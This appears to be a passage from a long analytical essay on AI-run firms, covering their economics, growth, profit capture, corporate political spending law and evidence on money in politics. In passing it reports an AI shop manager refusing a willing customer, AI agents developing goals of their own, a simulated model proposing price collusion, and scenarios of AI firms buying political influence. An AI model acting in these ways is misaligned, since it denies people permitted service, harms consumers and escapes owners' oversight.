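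An AI manager can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. This helps most in businesses that operate online and across time zones, and much less in those with few customers at night, such as cafés.

Owners and managers can also have conflicting interests. A human manager may want a higher salary, a larger department or an easy life, so shareholders spend money on bonuses, audits and boards to keep these wishes in check. An AI manager has no salary to raise, but it may still pursue something other than what the owner meant. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents pursue a task as they understand it and develop goals of their own along the way. Astra's refusal to serve a willing customer is a small example. The owner would therefore spend less on bonuses but perhaps just as much on supervision.

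Finally, an automated firm could reinvest all its profit, so larger profits would let it expand faster. Human-run firms can reinvest too, so this gives an automated firm an advantage only if it earns more or pays its owners less.

Most of these advantages are also open to a human-run firm that uses AI. Inc. Russia, drawing partly on the *Financial Times*, describes founders in Helsinki whose AI agent is coordinating the construction of a $500,000 laboratory, buying equipment and dealing with contractors. A startup called Rig says it did about eighteen months of development work in three months. But founders still have to check the agents' work, correct mistakes and assign new tasks, and some find that automation leaves them with more decisions to make. People still set these companies' strategy, so they are not algorithmic corporations.

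Automated firms will therefore win only if an AI working alone beats a human working with the same AI. It could if human approval slowed the company down or if human managers often overruled the AI when it was right. That is plausible in online advertising or trading, where decisions are frequent and each mistake loses little money, but much less so where a single bad contract could bankrupt the company. None of the trials tests this directly, since Andon Labs has not run a second shop in which a human manager uses the same model as Luna.

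### What competition would select for

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to improve automated firms even if many start out badly run. Their argument concerns the A-corp, their proposed company with human owners and AI managers. It starts from their "resource constraint thesis", which holds that whatever its goal, an AI needs money, energy and, above all, the computing power it runs on. Under their proposal, AIs would hold these resources through A-corps, so an AI manager trying to make its A-corp succeed would give authority only to AIs that shared its aims, and would audit them regularly.

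Some managers would get this wrong, perhaps by giving a careless or disloyal AI access to the company's money, and the company would lose it. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, badly organised A-corps would run out of money and computing power and fail, while those that happen to have sound internal controls would survive. The survivors would pursue consistent goals and try to avoid harming people, because paying damages would leave less money for those goals.

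The argument is convincing about gross waste, since a vending business that gives away its stock cannot afford to buy more. It is weaker as a prediction of which firms will come to dominate, because a firm can survive without growing. In Andon Labs' trial, the company that lost least was one of Astra's, which lost $18 and sold nothing. Ranking companies by the money they had left would put it ahead of Fable's, which found customers. Over many years, fixed costs would drain an inactive company's account, but a short period of competition can favour cautious firms over enterprising ones.

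Owners can also keep a company running while it loses money. Andon Market has lost money since it opened, and Andon Labs continues to run it because its mistakes are useful for research. Venture investors often do the same with companies they hope will become profitable later. When owners do this, competition eliminates unprofitable firms more slowly. The prediction that surviving firms will obey the law also assumes that breaking it costs more than it earns. That depends on how often authorities catch offenders and whether the company has enough money to pay the penalties.

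### How long it would take to overtake human-run firms

Even a large growth advantage takes time to change an economy. If automated firms produce a share s of total output and human-run firms produce the rest, the ratio of automated to human-run output, called the odds, is s/(1 − s). If automated output grows at a constant rate a and human-run output at a constant rate h, the odds after t years equal their starting value times e^(gt), where g = a − h is the growth advantage and e is about 2.718.

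If automated firms start with 1 percent of total output, the ratio of their output to that of all other firms is 1 to 99. This ratio has to grow 99-fold before they produce half of the total. The number of years this takes is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by their annual growth advantage. It would take about 46 years with an advantage of 10 percentage points a year, and about 15 years with an advantage of 30 points.

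| Starting share | 5-point advantage | 10-point advantage | 30-point advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 percent | 184 years | 92 years | 31 years |
| 1 percent | 92 years | 46 years | 15 years |
| 10 percent | 44 years | 22 years | 7 years |

The top row is probably closer to the present. World output in 2026 is about $126 trillion, according to Entrepreneur's *Software Ate the World. AI Will Eat the Winners*, so 0.01 percent would be $12.6 billion a year. Known AI-run businesses sell far less than that. Going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes as long as going from 1 to 50 percent, so automated firms could grow very fast for years before most people noticed them in the statistics.

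The model's least realistic assumption is that the advantage stays constant. Suppose automated firms have a 30-point advantage for five years, until rivals learn to use the same AI, and a 5-point advantage after that. They would grow from 1 percent to only about 4 percent in the first five years and would need another 62 years to reach half. The advantage could also widen if AI keeps improving while human managers do not.

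The model also leaves out conversion, in which the owners of a human-run company hand its decisions to an AI. Conversion can raise the automated share without any competitor going bankrupt. If a few large employers converted in the same year, the share could rise by several percentage points. Laws that require human managers in banking, medicine or other industries would limit the share. The calculation is therefore best used to check claims about speed. Someone who expects automated firms to produce half of all output by 2040 has to assume either enormous growth advantages or many conversions.

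### Who would keep the gains

Automated firms can grow this way only if they keep their savings, and competition tends to take those savings away. An Entrepreneur article puts the world's annual wage bill at about $66 trillion, but warns against treating it as money that AI companies are about to collect. A company that replaces workers with AI saves their wages at first. Its rivals then do the same and cut prices to win customers, and the first company has to follow. Software automated a great deal of clerical work over four decades, yet by the article's estimate the software industry captured only a few percent of the value of the labour it displaced.

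In the earlier example, AI raised a company's profit from $50,000 to $200,000 on sales of $1 million. If every competitor made the same saving and competition cut profits back to $50,000, customers would pay $850,000 for what used to cost $1 million. The automated firms would have won the market without making more profit than before, and their share of the economy in money terms might even fall as their prices fell.

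Cheap AI makes such imitation easier. Inc. Russia notes that competitors can more easily copy products built with AI, and Entrepreneur describes a single engineer who used an AI assistant to build free clones of Adobe's design programs and then of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An automated firm with a brand, patents or exclusive data could keep more of its profit.

Davis gives reasons to doubt that customers would get most of the benefit. The argument that they would assumes one price for everyone, but an AI-run company could estimate the most that each customer would pay and the least that each worker would accept, then charge and pay those amounts. Some of this already happens. In a test by the Groundwork Collective, 40 volunteers ordered the same goods from the same stores through Instacart at the same time and saw different prices. Instacart replied that its price tests were random. On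 the nursing app ShiftKey, nurses compete for hospital shifts by offering to work for less. Davis expects AI to extend these methods to suppliers, with an auction at every stage of production.

Whether a company can do this depends on the alternatives people have. A nurse who would work for $25 an hour can refuse that wage if three other hospitals would pay $40. Personal pricing therefore threatens people most where one platform dominates, or where several use the same data and avoid undercutting one another. Competing AI systems might try to coordinate in this way. In a simulation described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it.

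The companies that supply the AI might take the profit instead. If an AI manager saves a shop $150,000 a year and only one developer sells a good enough model, that developer can charge the shop nearly all of that. If several developers sell similar models, the price should fall towards the cost of running them. Two of the A-corp's proposers, Goldstein and Salib, argue for the second outcome in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market, such as local water supply, that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

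Recent rankings give their view some support. The ten best models in Andon Labs' simulation came from four developers, and Chinese models trailed Western ones by about 111 days. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best openly downloadable model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. A shop can probably manage with a model that is several months old, but a trading firm might pay a great deal for a three-month lead. Competition between model developers also would not prevent chip makers or power station owners from raising their prices. And a developer could keep its best model for its own companies, so that rivals could not buy it.

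Owners can slow a profitable firm's growth by taking money out of it. A company that finances its own growth can expand only as fast as its return on capital multiplied by the share of profit it keeps. Suppose an automated firm earns 20 percent a year on its capital and a human-run rival earns 10 percent. If both reinvest everything, the automated firm grows 10 percentage points faster. If its owners take half the profit as dividends and the rival's owners take nothing, both grow at 10 percent. A firm can replace the money it pays out by selling new shares, so this limit matters most for firms that cannot easily raise money. Taxes on profit also reduce what a firm can reinvest.

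### A large sector, a few giants and wealth without owners

People who worry about the wealth of automated firms often combine three outcomes that can occur separately. In the mildest, a great many automated firms together produce much of the world's output. Half of world output is about $63 trillion a year. Split among a million companies, that is $63 million each, and the companies would compete with each other for customers and often want different laws. But if they all ran on one developer's model, they might behave more alike than a million companies otherwise would.

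If ten companies produced the same $63 trillion, each would have sales of $6.3 trillion, which is larger than the economy of all but a few countries. Automation would lead to that much concentration only if there were some lasting barrier to competition, such as exclusive control of the best models. Savings on wages would not create such a barrier, because any company can make them. An economy could therefore become largely automated without becoming much more concentrated. A few human-run companies could also dominate an economy that had hardly any automated firms.

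The shares of an automated company can belong to its founders, to pension funds or to the state, and its profits then go to people, although perhaps to very few of them. Only an algorithmic entity, which has no human owner or controller, keeps all its wealth. This would help it grow, since nobody could demand a dividend. But it could not sell shares to investors without acquiring owners, so it would have to rely on loans and its own profits.

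Given those limits, Harari's scenario, in which an incorporated AI becomes perhaps the richest person in the United States, seems slow under ordinary conditions. An ownerless firm that started with $1 million and grew 20 percent a year would take 38 years to reach $1 billion and 72 years to reach $500 billion. If it doubled its money every year, it would reach $500 billion in 19 years, but it would have to keep finding large, profitable investments that better-funded rivals had not already found. Receiving a billionaire's existing fortune would shorten the process far more than any improvement in how the AI ran a shop.

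## The political rights that companies hold

An automated firm that became rich could spend money on politics in the same ways as any other company, unless a court or legislature decided otherwise. The rules vary by country and, in the United States, by the kind of spending. For example, a US company may spend any amount on advertisements praising a candidate for Congress but may not give that candidate any money.

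### What US companies may do

The Supreme Court first gave companies broad protection for political spending in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had banned companies from spending money on referendums that did not materially affect their business, and banks and other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. The Court struck down the ban five to four. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the First Amendment protects this kind of speech, and reasoned that an argument about taxes can inform voters whoever makes it. He declined to decide whether companies have the same free-speech rights as people.

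Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He argued that states give companies limited liability and a potentially endless life to make them efficient in business, but that the same advantages could be dangerous in politics. A company might use its economic power to obtain more advantages, as Harari's imagined AI donor does when it pays a politician for more AI rights.

*Citizens United* (2010) applied the principle in *Bellotti* to candidate elections. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026) recounts that Citizens United, a conservative group, wanted to run television commercials for its film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. Federal law banned companies and unions from paying for such messages. The Court struck down the ban, again by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government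 may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a company. The case concerned independent expenditures, which a spender does not coordinate with any candidate's campaign, and Kennedy concluded that these do not cause corruption. He also rejected an argument the Court had accepted in 1990, that a state may stop companies from using wealth built up with its help to gain an unfair advantage in elections. But eight of the nine justices let Congress require spenders to disclose who they are.

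Two months later, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to groups that make only independent expenditures. These groups, known as super PACs, may accept donations of any size from companies. Outside groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 federal elections, almost 12 times as much as in 2008, though these totals don't show how much the money changed results.

In 1907, Congress banned companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, and *Citizens United* left that ban in place. A company may set up a political action committee, or PAC, which can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. But the PAC has to raise that money through voluntary donations, mainly from the company's shareholders and managers, so an automated firm with no human shareholders or managers would have almost nobody to ask for donations. States set their own rules for state elections, and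 Virginia has long let companies give candidates as much as they like.

LLCs complicate the federal ban because election officials attribute some LLCs' donations to their owners. If an LLC has one human member and does not pay tax as a corporation, its donations count as that member's own and fall under the limit for individuals. Under Bayern's scheme, the founder leaves the company to a program, so there would be no member to whom officials could attribute a donation.

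Federal law also bans foreign nationals, including companies formed abroad, from spending money on US elections at any level. A foreign company's US subsidiary may spend what it earns in the United States, but no foreign national may take part in the decision. Congress wrote this rule for human decision-makers. If a Delaware company let an AI model trained in China decide how to spend its political budget, the model would not be a foreign national, since the law's definition covers foreign individuals and organisations. The model's developer would not have chosen any particular advertisement, but regulators would have to decide whether shaping the model that did counts as taking part.

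Companies have broad rights to lobby and to sue. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways did not break competition law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even if they meant to destroy it as a competitor. The Court later extended this protection to lawsuits, except for sham cases that a company brings only to burden a rival. Companies can also ask courts to strike down laws that restrict them.

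### Speech with no human speaker

If an AI writes an advertisement and a human director approves it, the company has the same protection as if a copywriter had written it. The legal question is harder if the AI chooses the candidate, the message and the budget, and no human looks at them. LoPucki argues that an AI in control of a company could use the company's right to spend on campaigns, but bases this only on *Citizens United*, and the justices in that case were thinking of companies run by people.

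One argument for protecting such speech is based on the interests of listeners. If the First Amendment protects speech because voters can learn from it, as Powell reasoned in *Bellotti*, an AI's criticism of a tax plan may be as useful to them as a banker's. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton developed this argument in 2016. A 1965 case gives it some support. The Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, relying on the rights of the people who wanted to read it without needing to give the foreign publisher any.

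Courts do not always put listeners' interests first. In 2011 a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending in elections, although some voters might have wanted to hear from the foreigners who challenged it, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without writing an opinion. The lower court reasoned that a political community may keep outsiders from helping to choose its government. A judge could treat an AI with no human owner as an outsider too. But the ruling left foreigners free to speak about political issues, so the judge might let the AI publish a report on taxes but not pay for a candidate's advertisements.

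The other argument derives a company's rights from the people behind it. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about religious exemptions, the Supreme Court explained that the law extends rights to companies to protect the people associated with them. On this view, an AI-managed firm with human owners has a good claim to protection, because the owners have chosen to speak through it. The owners may never see the firm's political advertisements, but shareholders in large companies seldom see theirs in advance either. Kennedy's answer in *Citizens United* was that shareholders can correct any abuse through their votes. Michael Siebecker, a law professor writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, has much less confidence in this safeguard. He argues that directors should have a duty to find out what shareholders want and that AI could help them do so.

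This argument does little for an algorithmic entity, which has no shareholders. Its founder might claim that the program carries the founder's own message, much as a charitable trust carries out a dead donor's wishes. That claim is plausible if the founder told the program to oppose a particular tax, but much less so if the program picked the issue years later and the founder disagrees with its choice.

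Judges have raised, but not resolved, the question of whether the First Amendment protects what an AI decides or writes for a company. In 2024 Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether, if a social media company lets an AI decide which posts are hateful, any human with First Amendment rights has made that choice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Neither case concerned election spending.

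*Citizens United* would therefore probably protect an AI-managed firm with human owners today, but it might not protect an ownerless one. This uncertainty matters less in practice because firms with human owners will probably have most of the money. An owner who feared losing in court could also personally approve each political payment, which would take a few minutes.

### Could AI-run companies donate to campaigns?

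Harari's warning that companies without humans could donate to campaigns is partly wrong about the United States. If his imagined AI billionaire gave billions of dollars directly to a presidential candidate, both would break the law. The AI's company could instead give the money to a super PAC, which could spend all of it supporting that candidate. This matters if the AI wants something in return, because the super PAC is not allowed to coordinate its spending with the campaign. But the candidate could easily find out who had paid for billions of dollars' worth of advertisements.

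His warning fits Argentina better. Argentina banned companies from donating to election campaigns in 2009, then lifted the ban in 2019. The 2019 law still barred some donors, including state contractors and foreign companies with no domicile in the country, and capped each donor's contributions at 2 percent of a campaign's spending limit. If Congress passes the companies bill, an automated company registered in Argentina would be a domestic company like any other and could donate within the cap. The bill's human administrator would not prevent this, since that person could approve the donation.

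The cap prevents one rich company from paying for a whole campaign, but 50 companies giving 2 percent each could. Fifty human-run companies would have to agree on a candidate, whereas one person or one AI could control 50 automated companies and make them all donate to the same candidate. A donation cap therefore works against companies that are cheap to set up only if officials count companies under the same control as one donor, which requires knowing who controls them.

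### Places where companies vote

In a few places, companies or people they choose may also vote in local elections. The best known is the City of London, the financial district at the centre of the capital, where business voters outnumber residents. A firm there with up to nine workers may appoint one voter. Larger firms may appoint one for every five workers up to 50, and one more for every 50 workers after that.

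Automation would reduce a firm's votes under this formula. A firm with 100 workers can appoint 11 voters, but if it replaced 95 of those workers with AI, it could appoint only one. The voters are people who vote in secret, so the firm cannot be sure they will support its preferred candidate.

Some Delaware towns tie votes to property instead. Fenwick Island, a small beach resort, lets companies that own property there vote in town elections. Newark, a larger city, used to let them vote in referendums. In a 2018 referendum on city borrowing, one property manager reportedly cast 31 votes, one for each LLC the manager controlled. Newark later changed its rules. In 2023 the town of Seaford asked the state to let companies vote there, and a bill to allow this passed Delaware's House of Representatives but not its Senate.

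The Newark case did not require AI and, as far as is known, broke no rules. Landlords often put each building in a separate LLC so that a lawsuit over one cannot put the others at risk, and under the city's rules, this ordinary precaution also gave them extra votes. If forming an LLC and keeping it for a year cost $400, 31 of them would cost $12,400, and 31 votes could decide a low-turnout referendum.

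An AI could easily form and manage a thousand LLCs, but under a rule like Newark's each would need property in the city to vote, and the land would cost far more than the companies. Automation would be much more dangerous in a place that gave every registered company a vote, where each extra vote would cost only the filing fee. No US state or national election works that way, so company voting is a threat to some small towns but not a likely route to national power.

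### Montana and Hawaii withhold the power to spend

Two US states have recently tried to end company spending on elections by changing company law. Hawaii's governor signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026. Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, or the Montana Plan, by 65 percent to 34 percent on 3 November (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The measure must have attracted many Republican voters even though the state Republican Party opposed it, because Donald Trump had won Montana by nearly 20 points in 2024 (CNBC, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United*).

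Montana voters had approved a direct ban in 1912, after decades in which mining magnates known as the Copper Kings dominated the state's politics. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 by five votes to four, finding no reason to treat it differently from the federal ban in *Citizens United*, as KTVH's *Group aims to limit corporate political spending in Montana* reports.

The new laws rely on the fact that a company has only the powers its state gives it. States usually let a company do almost anything a human can do in business. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB2471 CD2* (2026), which became Act 11, lets companies keep the powers they need for their lawful business but removes their power to take part, even indirectly, in candidate elections or ballot questions. For ballot questions, companies cannot spend money or give anything else of value to help either side.

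Both laws cover corporations, LLCs and nonprofit organisations, and Montana's also covers trusts and unions. Hawaii exempts genuine news reporting, commentary and editorials. The plan behind the two laws still allows companies to lobby legislators. A company that breaks Montana's law loses its privileges in the state, including limited liability, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*. Hawaii's law treats the forbidden spending as void and also takes away the company's privileges, according to LobbyComply Blog's *Hawaii Governor Signs Bill on the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026).

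Lawyers and reporters disagree about how far Montana's law reaches. Mabie describes a ban that includes federal elections, while Holtzman Vogel, a law firm, describes a ban on spending in state elections. The law exempts political committees, and Akintola concludes in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending* that companies would have to send their money through one. The Montana Republican Party expects a stricter effect, arguing in its lawsuit that it would lose much of the company money that now pays for its independent expenditures.

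### The First Amendment objection

Opponents argue that a state cannot avoid a constitutional right by rewriting its company law. Bradley Smith, a Republican former member of the Federal Election Commission, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that supporters were trying to get around the substance of a ruling with "semantic lawyerly tricks". In March 2026, a group of Montana businesses trying to keep the measure off the ballot made the related argument that the state cannot make companies give up free speech as a condition of doing business there (Thomas, 2026, *Group of Corporations, Industry Organizations Sue to Stop Anti-Dark Money Ballot Initiative*).

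Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, the think tank that devised the strategy, replies that no court has required a state to give companies the power to spend on politics. He reads *Citizens United* as protecting companies that have this power, but not as obliging states to grant it. The group Free Speech For People, in *FSFP statement in support of the Montana Plan*, adds that states historically gave companies only limited powers for narrow business purposes.

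The history is sound, but it may not be enough to support Moore's argument. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy acknowledged that states give companies special advantages such as limited liability, but wrote that a state cannot require companies to give up First Amendment rights in exchange. Moore's reply depends on a difference between taking away a right and never granting the power to use it. That difference seems weak when companies have had the power for years and the state removes it only for elections. Moore's reasoning would also let a state create newspaper companies with the power to print anything except criticism of the governor.

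Supporters of the Montana Plan have a better precedent in a 1983 case about charities. Gifts to US charities are tax-deductible, and in return the charities may do only limited lobbying. The Supreme Court upheld that rule, partly because a charity could still lobby through a sister organisation that could not receive tax-deductible gifts. Supporters can argue similarly that a company's owners remain free to spend their own money. But a tax deduction is a subsidy, and the Court may be less willing to treat a company's legal existence as one.

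Companies from other states are an even harder problem for the theory. Montana did not create a Delaware corporation or give it its powers. Under Initiative 194, however, such a company counts as doing business in Montana as soon as it spends money on a Montana election, so buying one advertisement brings it under the ban. Act 11 also covers out-of-state companies that do business in Hawaii. The Supreme Court held in 1922 that Arkansas could not revoke an out-of-state company's licence for using its right to go to federal court, and opponents can argue that free speech deserves at least as much protection.

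The states cannot easily give up the part of the law that covers outside companies. If the ban covered only companies registered in the state, a Montana company could register in Delaware and go on spending. Hawaii's legislature recognised this and made its law stay in force only as long as it applies to outside companies. This is a form of LoPucki's argument about competition between states.

### The lawsuits

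Lawyers from the Institute for Free Speech sued over the Montana initiative at 11:15 p.m. on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote. Their clients include the state Republican Party and the Frontier Institute, a conservative think tank. Besides the free-speech claim, they argue that the law is too vague to follow. Hansen reports in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations’ political spending* that Kendall Cotton, who runs the Frontier Institute, fears an organisation could lose its legal status for posting an opinion about a local property tax on Facebook.

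Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, agrees with the challengers on the main point, writing in a court filing that the law "plainly violates the First Amendment" under *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* (Nossaman, *Compliance Notes*, 2026). He will not defend the law but will enforce it until the court orders otherwise. The campaign behind the initiative has asked to defend the law in his place (O'Brien, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

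Hawaii's law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and faces two lawsuits. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced its own suit in September (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases. She heard arguments in the first on 13 October and plans to decide the Chamber's request to suspend the law from the written briefs alone. She had not ruled on either by 13 November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by an advocacy group that supports the law.

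Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, defended Act 11 in court, although her office had opposed the bill partly because it would be expensive to defend. The governor decided not to reappoint her, and her term ends on 7 December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask Matthew Dvonch, the nominee to succeed Lopez, for his position on the law.

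A Michigan case hints at how judges may respond, though the law there is different. In November, Michigan voters approved Proposal 2 with 81 percent of the vote. It restricts political contributions from utility companies and some government contractors, and extends disclosure rules. On 2 December a federal judge blocked part of it for 28 days, holding that a think tank was likely to win its claim that the law violated the First Amendment, according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*. The judge did not consider whether a state can withhold a power from companies.

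The lower courts will probably strike down the Montana and Hawaii bans, since they have to follow *Citizens United*. Only the Supreme Court can narrow that ruling, and Moore expects a final answer could take months or years. If Montana's ban falls, its voters will have banned company spending twice and lost in court both times. They could still elect legislators who ignore the companies' advertisements, but they could not stop the advertisements unless the Supreme Court changed its view or the US Constitution were amended.

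### What the bans would mean for automated firms

If the bans survive, they would apply to AI-run companies without officials having to identify them. Officials would need to know only that a company had spent money on an election. A rule aimed only at AI-run companies would also require them to find out whether a human or an AI had made the decision.

Human owners could lawfully get around the bans by taking the company's profits as dividends and spending them on politics as individuals, even on an AI's advice. Justin Levitt, a law professor who studies campaign finance, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that stopping company spending might not change much because wealthy people such as Elon Musk spend far more.

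An ownerless firm could not do this, because it has nobody to pay a dividend to. If it paid people to donate in their own names, it would break the laws against disguised donations. But the threat of losing limited liability, which would deter most companies, would do little to deter this one, because it has no owners whose houses and savings creditors could take. The threat of losing its legal existence would be a stronger deterrent, because it could then no longer own property or hold a bank account.

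## How far corporate money buys political outcomes

A company's right to spend money on politics gives it power only if the spending changes what the government does. Political scientists have looked for such changes for decades, mostly in the United States, where companies must disclose much of what they spend. They have found little evidence that donations buy votes in Congress, but better evidence that money buys meetings, well-connected lobbyists and changes to technical rules that few voters follow.

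### What companies spend

Companies, unions and other groups spent a record $5.1 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024 after inflation. Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025* gives a slightly higher total. Most of this money comes from business. Lee Drutman calculated in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that large companies and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every dollar spent by unions and public-interest groups combined. AI developers still spend comparatively little. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, almost 70 percent more than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

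The November 2026 elections were the most expensive in US history, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, though no single figure covers all the spending. USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) shows that candidates for Congress raised about $3.56 billion. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the tracking firm AdImpact forecast $11.6 billion of political advertising at all levels of government, compared with $8.9 billion in the 2022 midterms.

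Companies supplied a fairly small part of this in their own names. *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts $294 million from cryptocurrency, technology and online betting companies by the end of March 2026. That was 57 percent of all corporate money, which implies a total of about $516 million. Elon Musk alone spent at least $445 million over the campaign. The corporate figure excludes personal donations from executives and investors, and company donations to nonprofits that do not name their donors.

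These sums are small beside the profits of the largest companies. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year. At that rate, it earns the equivalent of the country's total annual spending on federal lobbying in 17 days, and of AdImpact's forecast for two years of political advertising in 38 days.

### Why firms do not spend more

If companies could buy policy, we would expect them to spend far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1972, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) uses the defence industry as one example. The industry gave roughly $10 million to candidates and parties in an election cycle, while the government was buying more than $130 billion of military goods a year. That is less than a cent for every $100 of contracts. If donations reliably won contracts,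 any firm that gave ten times as much would make a fortune, and its rivals would copy it until the advantage disappeared.

Only about 4 percent of donations from political action committees were at or near the legal maximum, so legal limits do not explain the restraint. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of them, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes in the unintended direction. They concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals, who give because they care about politics and can afford to, much as they might give to a charity.

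This account fits donations better than lobbying, on which companies spend much more. It also leaves out some political money. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and colleagues found that a company's charitable foundation gives more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joins a committee that matters to the company. They estimated that about 6 percent of corporate charitable giving is political in this sense, two and a half times what companies give through their political action committees.

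Lobbying can also be a good investment even though it seldom changes the result. Karam Kang (2016) studied energy companies and found that their lobbying had a very small effect on whether Congress enacted a policy, yet earned an average return of more than 130 percent. Suppose a tax rule is worth $500 million to a company, and $2 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 20 to 21 percent. The extra percentage point is worth $5 million on average, which is more than the lobbying costs, but the rule will still fail 79 percent of the time. Evidence that lobbying is profitable therefore doesn't show that companies usually get their way, which political domination requires.

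The puzzle's implications for automated firms depend on its explanation. If money changes few political decisions, a firm that doubled its wealth by replacing its managers with AI would gain little political influence, since the largest human-run companies can already afford to spend many times more on politics than they do. The firm would also gain little if influence is cheap, because a firm that can get what it wants for $2 million has no reason to spend $200 million.

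Automation would matter more if firms hold back from lobbying because their competitors share the benefits. In an industry of 50 equal companies, a tax break might be worth $1 billion in total. A $10 million campaign that raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points is worth $100 million to the industry but only $2 million to each company, so none of them would pay for it alone. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem. A single owner of all 50 companies would receive the whole benefit and would therefore pay for the campaign. If this explanation is right, a large automated sector would be much less of a threat with many competing owners than with a few owners controlling much of it.

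Fear of public anger may also restrain companies. A firm that sells phones or coffee might lose customers if it bought an election too openly. An automated firm that sold only to other automated firms would face less of this risk.

### Whose wishes policy follows

Another way to measure the power of wealth is to compare what different groups want with what the government later does. Gilens and Page (2014) did this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* for 1,779 proposed changes to national policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

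Gilens and Page found that when four-fifths of the well-off favoured a policy change, it happened about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent when only one-fifth favoured it. Interest groups' positions also predicted policy, and business groups had considerably more effect than mass-membership groups. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the well-off and the interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

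The study did not prove that the United States was an oligarchy, although news reports said it did. The rich people it described were at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, an amount many dentists earn. The study also did not measure political spending, so it cannot show that money caused the pattern. Politicians may follow the well-off because they are well-off themselves, or because richer people vote more often.

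The main objection is that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reexamined the 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in about 90 percent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the two groups' effects are hard to separate with this method because their opinions rise and fall together. In Bashir's simulations, the method could fail to detect middle-income citizens' influence even when they had some.

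The critics' count has its own weakness. If 52 percent of middle-income citizens and 85 percent of the rich support a bill, the count treats the two groups as agreeing, even though only the rich favor it by a wide margin. Still, a 53 percent success rate for the rich is very far from domination. Persson and Sundell (2024) found a similarly slight edge for the rich when they compared public opinion with policy in dozens of countries.

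The finding that middle-income and richer citizens mostly agree is less reassuring about a future with powerful automated firms. Middle-income citizens may often get what they want only because richer citizens want it too. In that case, they could get it less often if the owners of automated firms came to want something quite different from everyone else, for example on taxing companies that employ nobody.

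### What money does in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues asked randomly chosen lobbyists what they had been working on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed from 1999 to 2002 through more than 300 interviews. They then calculated how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
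| --- | --- |
| Senior officials as allies | 78 percent |
| Former officials among its lobbyists | 63 percent |
| Mid-level officials as allies | 60 percent |
| Wealth of the businesses on the side | 53 percent |
| Lobbying expenditure | 52 percent |
| Campaign donations | 50 percent |

In a study of lobbying by Baumgartner and colleagues, wealth, lobbying budgets and donations predicted the winner barely better than chance. This was partly because rich organisations were often on both sides, as when banks fight insurers. Most of the issues also ended with no change, so a group defending existing policy could win without outspending anyone. Baumgartner and colleagues argued that existing policy already reflects the power of the rich, who may have won those fights decades earlier, so they did not conclude that money is harmless. And because the study began with what lobbyists were working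 on, it could not include problems that no lobbyist had taken up.

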